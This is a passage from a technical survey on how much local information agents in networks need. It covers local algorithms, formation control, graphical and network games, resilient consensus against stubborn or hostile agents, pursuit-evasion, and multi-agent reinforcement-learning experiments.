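1. In almost all of these networks, any two sufficiently large active sets share either many members or few. No pair has an overlap in between.
2. Suppose a local rule produces sets that large. Run it once, redraw the random numbers of a fraction p of the agents, and run it again.
3. At p = 0 the two sets are identical, and at p = 1 they share few members. Each agent's choice depends only on the random numbers in its own view, so the expected overlap changes smoothly as p rises.
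4. For some p, the overlap must therefore fall in the range that step 1 rules out.

Comparing three sets instead of two lowers the limit from 85% to 79%, and Rahman and Virág reach 50% by comparing many.

The underlying cause is that the best choices of distant agents are correlated. The large active sets form separate clusters, and moving between clusters requires a substantial share of the agents to change at once. Whether an agent should be active depends on which cluster the rest of the network is moving toward, and the agent can't tell this from its local view. *Local Algorithms for Block Models with Side Information* (2015) also names long-range correlation and clustering as the obstacles.

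Random networks aren't always this difficult. Gamarnik and Sudan note that local rules come arbitrarily close to the largest possible matching on the same networks. Local rules also find nearly the largest active set on random networks where agents have on average at most about 2.7 neighbours. The negative result assumes that the network is much wider than each agent's view. A random network of a million agents with 20 neighbours each is about six hops across, so a view of six hops would cover nearly the whole network.

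### Formations that stretch like an accordion

In all these tasks, agents choose once. Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011), in *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, study agents that must hold a formation against constant random disturbances. In the simplest version, N agents form a ring and each has a single number, such as its position relative to its assigned place. Each agent continually moves towards its two neighbours, at a speed equal to β times the difference, while noise pushes it about. With β = 1 and noise of unit strength, their equation gives these typical errors (standard deviations):

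| Agents in the ring | Difference between neighbours | Distance from the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2,400 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 240,000 | 0.7 | 100 |

Neighbours stay close together, but the formation as a whole loses its shape. A distortion that stretches around the entire ring changes each gap only slightly, so the agents hardly react to it. Such long distortions make up a smaller share of all distortions in higher dimensions. As the number of agents increases, the variance of the distance from the average grows in proportion to that number on a ring, grows only with its logarithm on a flat grid, and levels off in a three-dimensional lattice.

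Vehicles do worse because they control their position only through their acceleration. Bamieh and colleagues prove that vehicles in a long row can't keep a rigid formation if they use only relative measurements from a fixed number of neighbours and have limited control effort. They conclude that, under certain conditions, a formation needs at least three dimensions to stay coherent.

The row of vehicles slowly stretches and contracts. This doesn't cause collisions, since the gaps between neighbours stay well controlled, but it may reduce how many vehicles a road can carry. It can happen even if disturbances don't grow from one vehicle to the next. Such growth is a separate problem that researchers have measured in real platoons.

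### Ways round the limits

A convention fixed in advance can replace distant information. If the transmitters are numbered in order along the row, the odd ones can take channel 1 and the even ones channel 2 without observing each other. Similarly, if exactly one agent is number 1, it can be the leader. But someone who sees the whole network has to assign the numbers, and adding a transmitter in the middle of the row forces half of the others to switch channels.

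Vehicles can follow a timetable, which Bamieh and colleagues call absolute feedback. In the ring model, if each agent also corrects its distance from a planned position at rate g, the variance of that distance never exceeds 1/(2g), whatever the size of the ring. Each agent still observes only itself and its neighbours.

Randomness helps when agents are too much alike. If each of n agents volunteers as leader with probability 1/n, exactly one volunteers about 37% of the time, without any messages. Greater reliability requires communication. *Time and Communication Complexity of Leader Election in Anonymous Networks* (2021) cites a proof that, on some networks, randomized methods with a high enough chance of success still need time on the order of the diameter, even if the agents know it. For maximal matching, Balliu and colleagues show that the lower bound holds even if all the agents share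 the same random numbers.

A few long links can greatly shorten distances. A row of 1,000 transmitters is 999 hops long. If a central hub has a link to every fiftieth transmitter, starting with number 25, each transmitter is at most 25 hops from a linked one. These twenty links bring every pair of transmitters within 52 hops of each other. The leader of a platoon does something similar when it broadcasts its position to every vehicle, though the vehicles then all depend on a single sender.

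More rounds of messages also give each agent information from farther away. At ten rounds per second, however, 333 rounds take 33 seconds, which is fine for assigning channels but too slow for braking. For the vehicles, any fixed number of extra hops still fails once the row is long enough.

### Which assumptions the tasks break

These results are consistent with the theorems about fading influence. Under a given policy, a transmitter's reward depends only on the channels that it and its neighbours choose, and those choices depend only on what is in their views. The theorems about good local policies need further conditions. Gamarnik, Goldberg and Weber, for example, require near-ties between an agent's best actions to be rare. When a transmitter has two channels, neither channel is better in itself, so the two tie exactly until its neighbours choose. Ties also occur in consensus when the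 inputs are mixed, because either value is acceptable as long as everyone picks it.

Ties between equally good solutions aren't enough to make distant information necessary. With three channels there are still ties, but a transmitter can find a channel that works whatever its two neighbours choose, so agents can break the ties locally with hardly any effect further away.

On the dense random networks, the coupling between neighbours exceeds the limit. The condition of Gamarnik, Goldberg and Weber allows only weak effects between neighbours, and these must be weaker still when agents have more neighbours. A ban on activating two neighbours amounts to an unlimited penalty, and d is also large. Vertex cover has an equally strict rule for every link, and its worst networks also include agents with a huge number of neighbours.

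The formations break the contraction condition. If time moves in short steps, each agent's new position is a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' old positions, plus noise. The weights add up to 1, but the row-sum test requires a total below 1. Correcting towards a timetable brings the total below 1, which is why this correction works for formations of any size.

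## Theory of local information among rivals and attackers

The agents so far have shared one goal and followed the policies their designer chose. Rivals each maximize their own reward, so there is no single best joint policy to measure them against. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Local information is enough for a rival if what it observes nearby lets it play its part in an equilibrium, or come close enough that it would gain little by switching to any other policy.

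An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. The two radio users who both transmit whenever they have a packet are in equilibrium, even though most of their packets collide.

### Payoffs that stop at the neighbours

In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours on a graph. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013) uses this structure to describe large games compactly. For example, a game with twenty players in a row, each with two actions, takes about 21 million numbers to describe if every player's payoff table covers all twenty players, but 152 if each table covers only the player and its neighbours.

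The equilibrium can nevertheless depend on every player, because a player's best action depends on what its neighbours do, which depends on what their neighbours do, and so on. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (2012) gives an example with three players in which player 1's payoff depends on player 2 alone, yet player 3 affects player 1's strategy.

Kearns and colleagues find equilibria on a tree by passing tables from the leaves to the root. Each table marks the pairs of strategies, one for a player and one for the next player towards the root, for which all the players further out can be in equilibrium. The root then picks a strategy and passes the choice back towards the leaves. Every message goes to a neighbour, but information crosses the whole tree twice.

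Rivalry also makes the computation harder. A team can quickly find its best joint action on any graph that is narrow enough, such as the chain of twenty agents. For rivals, *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* reports that exact equilibria are easy to find when no player has more than two neighbours. On somewhat wider graphs, even those that still resemble a path, the problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

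### A row of rival shops

Suppose shops stand along an endless street and each chooses an advertising budget. A shop's best budget is a private term b, which reflects its own customers, plus β times the sum of its two neighbours' budgets:

xᵢ = bᵢ + β(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁)

This is a simple case of the network game that Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) analysed in *Who's Who in Networks*, where one player's effort can make its neighbours' effort more worthwhile.

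If one shop's private term rises by 1 and the effect on the equilibrium is multiplied by f with each hop, the equation for a shop d hops away becomes fᵈ = β(fᵈ⁻¹ + fᵈ⁺¹), or f = β(1 + f²). The solution below 1 is f = (1 − √(1 − 4β²))/(2β). The shop's own budget rises by 1/√(1 − 4β²), which is more than 1 because its neighbours respond to it and it responds to them.

| β | Factor per hop | Rise at the shop itself | Rise 5 hops away | Rise 20 hops away |
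|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.05 | 0.000002 |
| 0.49 | 0.82 | 5.03 | 1.83 | 0.09 |

From the first row to the second, β rises by less than a quarter, but the effect five hops away becomes 35 times as large. At β = 0.5 the factor reaches 1 and influence stops fading. If all the private terms are positive, the endless street then has no equilibrium, because each shop keeps raising its budget in response to the others. A street with two ends still has an equilibrium, since the end shops have only one neighbour. But the effect of a rise at the first shop declines linearly towards the far end, so the shop halfway along raises its budget by about half as much, however long the street.

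Golub (2018), in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, explains such equilibria as sums over walks, sequences of steps along edges that may double back. A walk of l steps carries one shop's private term to another with weight βˡ. There are 2ˡ such walks from each shop, so their total weight is (2β)ˡ. When β is below 0.5, this total shrinks as the walks get longer. At 0.5, it is the same for every length.

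On other graphs, a unique equilibrium requires β times the graph's spectral radius to be below 1. The limit on β is 0.25 for a large street grid and about 0.1 for a hub with 99 neighbours and no other links. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2021) shows that players who keep responding to each other may never settle when β is exactly at the limit. For example, if shops on a ring have no private terms, β is 0.5, and budgets start out alternating between 0 and 1 around the ring, every shop switches to its neighbours' budget in each round.

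Coupling also determines where an outsider could do most damage. Ballester and colleagues describe a network in which one player is the only bridge between two tight groups of five. Suppose every private term is 1. At β = 0.1, total effort is 19.6, and removing one of the bridge's contacts cuts it by 3.3, compared with 2.9 for removing the bridge. At β = 0.2, total effort is 91.7, and removing the bridge cuts it by 41.7, compared with 40.3 for a contact. As β rises, influence fades more slowly, and the best target shifts from the player with the most links to the one that connects the two groups.

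### When rivals can compute their part locally

Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, extend this analysis to a wide class of games, including games over time with random shocks. They assume that when the average action of a player's neighbours changes, the player's best action changes by at most ρ times as much, with ρ below 1. In the row of shops, ρ is 2β. The best-response map is then a contraction, so players who repeatedly respond to each other converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point.

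After k rounds of responses from a fixed starting point, a player's action depends only on the shocks of players fewer than k hops away, and it is within ρᵏ of the largest possible action from equilibrium. Two consequences follow:

- If the shocks are independent, distant players' actions are almost uncorrelated. For two players d hops apart, the bound on the covariance shrinks as ρ^(d/2). The exponent is half the distance because the two players' neighbourhoods don't overlap until each extends about halfway to the other.
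- A player can solve the game on its own k-hop neighbourhood, with all actions outside set to zero. Its answer differs from its true equilibrium action by at most 2ρᵏ times the largest possible action. If everyone does this, the most that any player could gain by switching shrinks at the same rate.

For the row of shops, the guarantee overestimates how many hops are needed to bring the error below 1% of the largest possible budget. It gives 24 hops at β = 0.4 and 263 at β = 0.49, but solving the row exactly shows that 7 and 26 are enough.

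A shop needs even less information if it can see its neighbours' equilibrium budgets. Neuman and Tuschmann prove that the equilibrium actions on the boundary of a region determine all the actions inside it. The two adjacent budgets reflect everything further away, so a shop that knows them can ignore the rest of the street.

These results require actions that can vary smoothly and a payoff with a single peak, so they don't apply to a choice between two directions, as on the street with the reversible lane.

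In very large populations, a rival gains almost nothing from seeing every other agent's state. *Mean Field Games* (2026) and *Graphexon Mean Field Games on Large Network Limits* (2026) study networks with many agents at each node. Both prove that when one agent switches from its local strategy to one that uses all the other agents' states, the advantage it gains vanishes as the network and its populations grow. Individual shocks average out, so knowing them all hardly helps. But the theorems limit only what this agent gains for itself, not the harm it could do to others if it were willing to accept a worse outcome.

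### Learning among rivals

Learning is harder for rivals because each agent faces others whose policies keep changing. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games*, address this by assuming a potential function, which changes by exactly as much as a player's own value when that player changes its policy. Players who each improve their own value therefore also increase the function, so they can't keep cycling through the same policies.

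The networked version gives each agent its own potential function, which has to match only the gains of agents within a fixed number of hops. In the main example, commuters travel across a road network. Each step carries a fixed time penalty, and using a road adds a congestion penalty equal to the number of commuters on it. A commuter can avoid the congestion penalty by waiting. Agents choose actions using only their own state, and use information from up to κ hops away only while learning, as in the algorithm of Qu and colleagues.

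Zhou and colleagues present their result as the first of its kind for competing agents that doesn't depend on the number of agents. That number doesn't appear in the main bound, but the bound contains a factor D, defined as one divided by the smallest share of (discounted) time that the network spends in any joint state. Those shares add up to 1, so D is at least the number of joint states, which is about ten trillion for the ten traffic signals. D also multiplies the square root of the truncation error, and at γ = 0.9 it would take about 570 hops to offset D alone. The theorem supports the method in principle, but it doesn't justify letting agents see only a few hops away on a network of any interesting size.

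It also requires all agents to follow the same learning rule. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to some implicit coordination, which a real rival might refuse.

### Rivals that do better by looking away

Local policies can even help when information is poor. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from games in which each robot's control is a weighted sum of all the robots' states. It then penalises the weights that link one robot's control to another's state. The penalty acts on all the weights for a pair of robots together, so increasing it removes whole links. In a simulation with four robots driving to separate goals, two robots stopped responding to each other once they had passed.

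In a simulation of three robots, sparse policies cut costs by up to 77%. Robot 1 follows a winding path across a square 60 metres wide, while robots 2 and 3 try to keep their places in a triangle. Each robot knows its own state exactly but receives noisy readings of the others' states. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of 50 noise levels and 100 penalty levels from 100 starting positions, and compared the sparse policies with the standard equilibrium policy under the same noise.

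Sparse policies did better for robots 2 and 3 in about 82% of the trials, and at every noise level above zero, at least one penalty did better than no penalty. Robot 1's costs hardly changed because it doesn't depend on the others.

However, the comparison favours the sparse policies, because the standard policy treats every reading as exact, even at the highest noise level, where a typical error is 45 metres on a 60-metre course. An engineer would normally filter such readings first, by combining them with earlier ones and with knowledge of how the robots move. The experiment is good evidence that a robot should discount unreliable information about others, but it doesn't show that a robot with a short view can match one with accurate readings of everyone.

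### Too many equilibria

A contraction guarantees a single equilibrium, but many games have several. Kearns and colleagues note that the number can be exponential in the number of players, or infinite. When two robots meet in a corridor, for example, it is an equilibrium for both to keep left or for both to keep right. If each robot computes a different equilibrium, they will collide, although each has solved the game correctly.

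In the task with separate goals, Liu and colleagues also found that different penalties led to different equilibria, in which the robots passed each other in different orders. Robots with different penalties might therefore each expect the other to give way. The robots avoided this in the simulation because one computation produced all their policies.

Messages help players agree on an equilibrium, but inefficiency falls slowly as the messages reach further. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) studies players who want to match their neighbours and can exchange messages up to r hops away. On a ring, the best arrangement that doesn't favour one action in advance appoints leaders whose choices the players around them copy, and its inefficiency is 1/(2r + 1). To halve the inefficiency, players have to communicate about twice as far, whereas under a contraction a fixed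 number of extra hops is enough.

Players can also reach an equilibrium by repeatedly responding to what they see. *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (2021) shows that the LOCAL model can simulate this process with on the order of log* n extra rounds. So if no local algorithm can find an equilibrium quickly, neither can players who respond to their neighbours. In *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026), some equilibria disappear when players observe only some of their neighbours, and when none is left, play generally keeps fluctuating.

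Even when players settle, they may settle on a poor equilibrium. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the price of anarchy, the value of the worst equilibrium as a share of the best result that local policies can achieve. In one example, two players each choose X or Y once and keep that choice for two rounds. In the first round, each earns 2 if they match and nothing otherwise. In the second, each earns 1 for every player at Y. Each player can earn at most 4 in total, when both choose Y. The players are also in equilibrium if each chooses X with probability 3/4, but then each earns an average of only 1.75, or 44% of the best. This is a lower share than in either round played separately, where every equilibrium is worth at least half of the best result.

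The price of anarchy doesn't include the optimality gap. If the best local policies achieve half of what fully informed ones could, and the worst equilibrium achieves 44% of what the best local policies do, then the worst equilibrium achieves 22% of what fully informed policies could.

### An agent that leaves its policy

A hostile agent isn't trying to earn anything for itself, so an equilibrium doesn't restrain it. It can also invalidate a test the network has already passed. The test of Chakraborty and colleagues relies on the agents' expected policies, so it no longer applies when an agent abandons its expected policy.

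The network in which 99 agents copy a hub passes the test if the hub acts randomly enough. But a hostile hub can copy one accomplice, which raises the accomplice's influence on the other 98 agents from 1% to 100% although the graph has not changed. The row-sum test allows for the strongest possible reactions, so this network fails it even before the hub changes its behaviour.

Where the row-sum test passes, it still holds under attack and limits the damage. Suppose that every row sums to at most ρ and that honest agents react only to their own states. The difference between the network with and without the attack may be total at the hostile agent, but each hop away multiplies it by at most ρ, because the test already covers any reaction the honest agents could have. An agent d hops away therefore loses at most ρᵈ of its reward range per step, whatever the attacker does and however far it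 sees. With several attackers, d is the distance to the nearest one.

### One stubborn agent

Many networks reach agreement by repeated averaging, in which each agent replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. The row-sum test fails here, as it does for the formations. A stubborn agent, which influences its neighbours but never changes its own number, eventually brings all the others to that number if the network is connected.

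For the proof, let w be the smallest weight and D the number of hops from the stubborn agent to the agent furthest from it.

1. Averaging never increases the largest gap between any agent's number and the stubborn agent's.
2. After D rounds, the stubborn agent's number has reached everyone and makes up at least wᴰ of each agent's number.
3. The largest gap therefore shrinks by at least a share wᴰ every D rounds, and tends to zero.

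Distance delays the effect but doesn't weaken it. Suppose agent 1 in a row holds its number at 1 and the others start at 0. Each round, every other agent replaces its number with the average of its own and its two neighbours' numbers. The last agent has only one neighbour, so it counts its own number twice. In a row of ten, the last agent gets halfway to 1 after about 100 rounds. In a row of a hundred, it takes about 11,000 rounds, so a short test of a large network could easily miss the problem.

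If two stubborn agents at opposite ends of a line hold different numbers, the agents between them never agree. Their numbers settle at evenly spaced values between those two, whatever numbers they started with.

Honest agents can protect themselves by always giving some weight to their own original number. If that weight is 20% and the neighbours' average gets the other 80%, the equation is the same as for the row of shops at β = 0.4, and the stubborn agent's influence halves with every hop. However, the honest agents then no longer fully agree with each other.

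### Teammates who need the same coin

An opponent can also make local information insufficient even when every teammate is loyal. Suppose two teammates each choose left or right, and an opponent tries to guess their choice. The team wins if their choices match and the opponent guesses wrong. The opponent knows how they decide, but not the result of any coin they toss.

If the teammates share a coin, they always match and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so they win half the time. With separate fair coins, they match only half the time and win a quarter of the time. Biased coins don't help. If the teammates independently choose left with probabilities p and q, the opponent guesses whichever match is more likely, so the team's chance of winning is the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4. If ten teammates must all match, they win at most once in 1,024 games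 on average with separate coins, but still win half the time with a shared one.

Without an opponent, the team would need no coin, since both members could always go left. In general, a shared coin never raises the best average result a team can get in a fixed environment. The average over the coin's outcomes can't exceed the result under the best outcome, so the team could agree in advance to act as if the coin had landed that way. The team can't rely on this against an opponent who learns what it agreed on.

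Teammates can use a shared coin without seeing their environment, but they must all learn the result. If one agent tosses the coin during play, spreading the result takes at least as many rounds of messages as consensus. The team can instead prepare a secret list of random choices beforehand. With either method, the teammates win nothing if the opponent intercepts the messages or the list.

### Discarding extreme values

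Honest agents can guard against stubborn agents, and others that report false numbers, by ignoring the neighbours whose numbers differ most from their own. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analyse such a rule in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. In each round, an honest agent discards the F highest of its neighbours' numbers that are above its own, and the F lowest that are below it. If there are fewer than F on one side, it discards all of those. It then averages the rest with its own number, without needing to know which agents are hostile.

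The rule works only on suitable graphs, because two groups that each discard the other's numbers may never agree. Suppose the left half of a street grid starts at 0 and the right half at 1, with F = 1. Each agent along the middle has one neighbour on the other side and discards that neighbour's number as extreme. Both halves therefore keep their starting numbers forever, even without an attacker.

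A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F hostile neighbours, the honest agents converge to a common number between their lowest and highest starting numbers. This holds if each hostile agent shows the same number to all its neighbours at any given time, even if it keeps changing that number.

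Many links aren't enough by themselves. If two groups of fifty are linked so that each agent is connected to everyone else in its own group and to one partner in the other, each agent has fifty neighbours. But the graph is only 1-robust, and the two groups can get stuck in the same way as the two halves of the grid.

A slightly wider view can be enough if the links are in the right places. A row in which each agent observes only the next one on either side is 1-robust, so it can't tolerate any attackers under this rule. If each agent observes three on either side, the row is 3-robust whatever its length. It then tolerates any number of attackers, as long as they are at least seven places apart. (Closer together, two of them could be neighbours of the same honest agent.)

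Even with this defence, attackers can push the result towards either end of the honest range, and honest agents with unusual but correct information lose influence. The agents also can't easily check that they are safe. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2015) prove in *A Notion of Robustness in Complex Networks* that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network.

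### Pursuit with a short view

In pursuit games, an evader moves through the graph and tries not to be caught. Suppose three corridors, each 100 steps long, meet at a junction. A pursuer who sees the whole building can trap the evader at a dead end by always walking towards it.

Where long corridors meet at a junction, a pursuer who sees only five steps can't guarantee a capture by following a fixed route. The pursuer has to go almost to the end of a corridor to rule it out. Meanwhile, an evader who knows the route can cross the junction unseen into a corridor the pursuer won't search next.

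The pursuer can solve this problem by choosing at random, which also helped the team against the guessing opponent. If the pursuer returns to the junction and tosses a coin to choose between the other two corridors, it traps the evader half the time. A second pursuer also solves the problem by guarding the junction while the first searches each corridor in turn.

*Limited Visibility Cops and Robber* (Clarke, Cox and colleagues, 2020) studies how many pursuers it takes to guarantee a capture on a graph when they see the evader only within a fixed distance. It divides the task into finding the evader and catching it, and which part takes more pursuers depends on the graph. Seeing farther therefore helps on graphs where the evader is hard to find, but may not help where it can escape pursuers who already see it.

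A short view can also make capture slower without requiring more pursuers. Isler and Karnad (2008), in *The Role of Information in the Cop–Robber Game*, consider graphs on which one pursuer with a full view always wins. They prove that a pursuer with little or no view can still catch the evader on all of these graphs, even if the evader sees everything. But capture can take exponentially longer.

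The number of pursuers needed also depends on how much the evader sees. In *Randomized Pursuit-Evasion in Graphs* (Adler, Räcke and colleagues, 2003), neither side sees the other, and one pursuer using a randomized search can catch the evader on any connected graph of n places. The expected number of rounds is at most of order n log D, where D is the graph's diameter. In *Randomized Pursuit-Evasion with Local Visibility* (Isler, Kannan and Khanna, 2006), the evader sees pursuers on adjacent places. One pursuer is then no longer enough on every graph, but two catch the evader with high probability.

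## Simulation experiments with trained agents

Many of the theorems guarantee little at the short ranges that real agents have, so researchers also train agents in simulation and measure their rewards. In the basic experiment, they train agents several times on one task with the same learning algorithm and compare the rewards, changing only whether each agent observes its own state, its neighbourhood or everything.

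More information can make a trained policy worse, even though it can't make the best possible policy worse, because an agent can ignore what it doesn't need. A traffic signal's policy has one input if it uses only its own queue, five with a two-hop view and ten with a view of the whole street, and the signal has to learn during training which of them matter. If agents with global information earn less reward than agents with local information, training must have failed to make good use of the extra inputs. If the local agents earn less, they may lack information they need, or their neural network may have handled the data badly. Equal rewards could mean either that distant information isn't useful or that the learner couldn't use it.

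The choice of algorithm can matter more than the information agents receive. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation*, Nayak, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave several standard algorithms the same global information on a navigation task with three agents. With the best algorithm, all three agents reached their goals in 96% of test episodes, while with another they did so in 23%.

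### One, three or five neighbours

In that task, each agent must reach its own goal on a flat surface without hitting other agents or obstacles. It loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal, loses 5 for a collision and gains 5 for being at the goal. The team's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards.

Nayak and colleagues first trained three agents with RMAPPO, the best standard algorithm, in a setting with three obstacles. In the own-state version, each agent knew only its own position, velocity and goal location. In the neighbourhood versions, it also received the positions of up to one, three or five objects within a fixed distance. In the global version, it received the positions of all five other objects, wherever they were. The agents with global information earned clearly more reward than those in the other versions.

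With five neighbours, the rewards were much lower than in the global version. This is odd because there are only five other objects, so an agent close to all of them receives the same information in both versions. Nayak and colleagues blame the way the program joins the neighbours' data. The neural network needs a list of fixed length, so when an object is out of range, the program fills its place with zeros. As objects come and go, the same place in the list switches between a real position and a blank. The network would also receive a relative position of zero for an object exactly where the agent is, so it can be impossible to tell a blank from a collision.

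This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. When an object is out of range, the list has a blank and the agent doesn't know the object's position. Either could have lowered the reward.

### Adding up neighbours on a graph

The method that Nayak and colleagues propose, InforMARL, replaces the list with a graph:

1. Each agent gets an edge to every object within its sensing radius. The data for each object are its type and its position, velocity and goal relative to the agent.
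2. A neural network gives each neighbour a weight, which depends on the data, and adds up the weighted data.
3. The network does this twice, so an agent also receives some of what its neighbours gathered from their own neighbours.
4. The result has the same length however many neighbours there are. The agent combines it with its own state to choose an action.

An object out of range adds nothing to the sum, so there are no blanks, and the order of the neighbours makes no difference. The table shows how often all agents reached their goals in 100 test episodes.

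| Method | Information | 3 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InforMARL | Local | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RMAPPO | Global | 96% | 88% | 79% |
| Best of the other graph methods | Local | 35% | 3% | 0% |

The comparison shows that agents can solve this task reliably without seeing everything. The agents with "global" information received only the positions of the others, whereas InforMARL agents also received the velocities and goals of nearby agents. Knowing where a neighbour is heading makes it much easier to avoid. Passing data on twice also extends an InforMARL agent's view to as much as two sensing radii. Because the neural network, the kind of information and its range all differed, the comparison doesn't show that seeing less is better.

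The other graph methods also used local information, but they failed. Nayak and colleagues point out that two of them represented only agents in the graph, not obstacles, so their agents could not steer around obstacles.

Because the sum has a fixed length, the same policy also works in groups of other sizes. Agents trained in groups of three all reached their goals in every test with fifteen agents, although collisions per agent rose from 0.40 to 1.28. A network that takes a list of every object's position couldn't accept the longer input.

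The graph also allows a cleaner experiment, because the sensing radius can grow without lengthening the input. Nayak and colleagues trained InforMARL with radii from 0.1 to 5 metres. Agents with a radius of 0.1 or 0.2 metres earned less reward than the rest, and increasing the radius beyond 0.5 metres added little.

The threshold makes sense given the agents' speed. An agent can move about 0.2 metres in one step, so two agents heading towards each other can get 0.4 metres closer. With a view of 0.2 metres, they may collide before either has seen the other. With a view of 0.5 metres, they have roughly one step's warning. Each agent has its own goal, so it needs to know about the others only to avoid collisions.

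### When more neighbours make no difference

Zhao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the first experiment on neighbours. Their agents earned about the same whether they observed the two or the eight nearest agents, and their learning algorithm was from the same family as RMAPPO.

Part of the difference comes from the inputs. An agent that always observes its nearest two or eight neighbours, however far away they are, has no missing entries in its input. The tasks also differ. In the navigation task, overlooking one obstacle can cause a collision. The agents of Zhao and colleagues had to spread out, and overlooking the eighth-nearest neighbour does very little harm in that task.

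Zhao and colleagues also started from a wider view. They trained no agents that observed only one other agent or none, so their experiment couldn't detect the gain from the first neighbour or two. Their results fit well with those from the test of sensing radii, because in both, agents that already saw what was close to them gained little from seeing further.

### When the map outgrows the view

A view that is wide enough on a small map may be too narrow on a large one. *NVIF* (Chai, Zhu and Zhao, 2022) used a game in which agents move around a grid and eat food, which takes several bites. The food is always in the same places in one version, while in the other its position changes at random from game to game. Some agents used only their own limited view, and others also exchanged messages with their neighbours.

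| Food | Map width | Agents | Reward with own view only | Reward with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same places | 24 | 27 | 705 | 705 |
| Same places | 48 | 56 | 1,890 | 1,908 |
| Same places | 96 | 115 | 402 | 4,109 |
| Random places | 24 | 15 | 132 | 134 |
| Random places | 48 | 29 | −102 | 379 |
| Random places | 96 | 49 | −289 | 1,182 |

On the small maps, an agent can see most of the map, so messages hardly help. When food appears at random on a larger map, only some of the agents can see any at the start. The others can't know which way to go unless another agent tells them. This missing information is a good explanation for the low rewards on the larger map.

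Missing information is a poor explanation for the other large gap, 402 against 4,109. Each agent knows its own position, and the food on that map stays in the same place, so an agent could learn where to go without any messages. Chai and colleagues also say that agents in this version can decide without access to the global state. The agents with only their own view probably failed because 115 of them were learning at once on a map where rewards are far apart. Someone who ran only this version might have concluded that the agents needed to see further.

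Chai and colleagues also let every agent exchange messages with every other agent. On the medium-sized maps, these agents did worse than those that exchanged messages only with neighbours, but better than those with no messages. All-to-all messages include everything neighbours could send, so this is another case where extra information made training harder.

An agent's neighbours in this game are the nearest agents above, below, left and right of it, however far away they are. Neighbours pass on what they receive, so news of food can cross the whole map in several steps. The experiment supports sending messages through neighbours, but its successful agents did not rely on local information alone.

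### Learning from nearby rewards

An agent can also use different amounts of information during training, even if it observes the same things when it acts. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* isolates this difference by giving every version the same neural network for choosing actions and varying only the critic. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and agents no longer need it once training ends.

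The paper's own critic spreads each reward over the dependence graph. It multiplies the reward by γ and divides it equally among the agents that directly affect the one that earned it, including that agent itself. For each step of delay before the reward, it divides every share again in the same way. In the row of traffic signals with γ = 0.9, signals 4, 5 and 6 would each get credit for 30% of what signal 5 earns now. For what signal 5 earns one step later, signals 3 to 7 would get 9%, 18%, 27%, 18% and 9%. The shares add up to the reward's discounted value.

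In one test, firefighters choose which houses to go to while fires spread at random between adjacent houses. The average fire level is the measure of success, and lower is better.

| Rewards that count for an agent during training | Average fire level |
|---|---|
| Its own | 2.964 |
| Its own and its direct neighbours' | 2.713 |
| Everyone's, equally | 2.983 |
| Everyone's, spread over the graph | 2.637 |

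The differences are many times larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.007. Agents that counted everyone's rewards equally did no better than agents that counted only their own, as Bagnell and Ng's theorem suggests for a large team. Most of the improvement came from adding the direct neighbours' rewards to an agent's own, and the rest came from sharing rewards beyond direct neighbours.

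The paper also varies communication, in two tasks where radio transmitters choose their power and are penalised for each message. On service quality, agents that learned when to send messages scored 0.32, those that always sent them scored 0.30, and those that never did scored 0.27. On energy efficiency the scores were 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4, in the same order. Nearby information was therefore worth the penalty in both tasks, but these scores are averages over several penalty sizes and don't show how well the agents would do if messages carried no penalty.

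In a further test, on graph colouring, policies trained on random graphs of 5,000 agents remained the best on graphs of 10,000. But the method works only when the graph is known and doesn't change. According to the paper, reducing the credit for distant rewards can also hurt performance when a task requires long-range coordination, and none of its experiments includes such a task.

### Policies for changed conditions

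*Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether local policies still work when conditions change. It trained radio users on grids of 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 cells, where new packets arrived with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each user's policy depended on its neighbourhood and on an estimate of the arrival rate. The paper then tested the users at a new rate, usually 0.65, which they estimated from a few recorded runs.

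Over the first 30 episodes at the new rate, these users did better than users trained in three other ways, including from scratch. In a similar test on traffic networks of 9, 16 and 25 junctions, the method led to shorter queues and adapted faster than training from scratch.

The new arrival rates were all between 0.6 and 0.7, within the range the users had seen in training, so this is a mild test of how they handle change. Liang and colleagues also didn't repeat the training enough times to report error bars.

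The method first works out which variables in a neighbourhood matter and drops the others. In one example, this cuts a policy's input from 20 numbers to 10. The discarded numbers were a signal-quality reading that has no effect on success and grid coordinates that add nothing to the known graph. The experiment shows that the method can find irrelevant variables, but not how many of the variables in a real radio network are irrelevant, so it is not strong evidence that agents need even less information than their neighbourhood provides.

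### Two arms and one load

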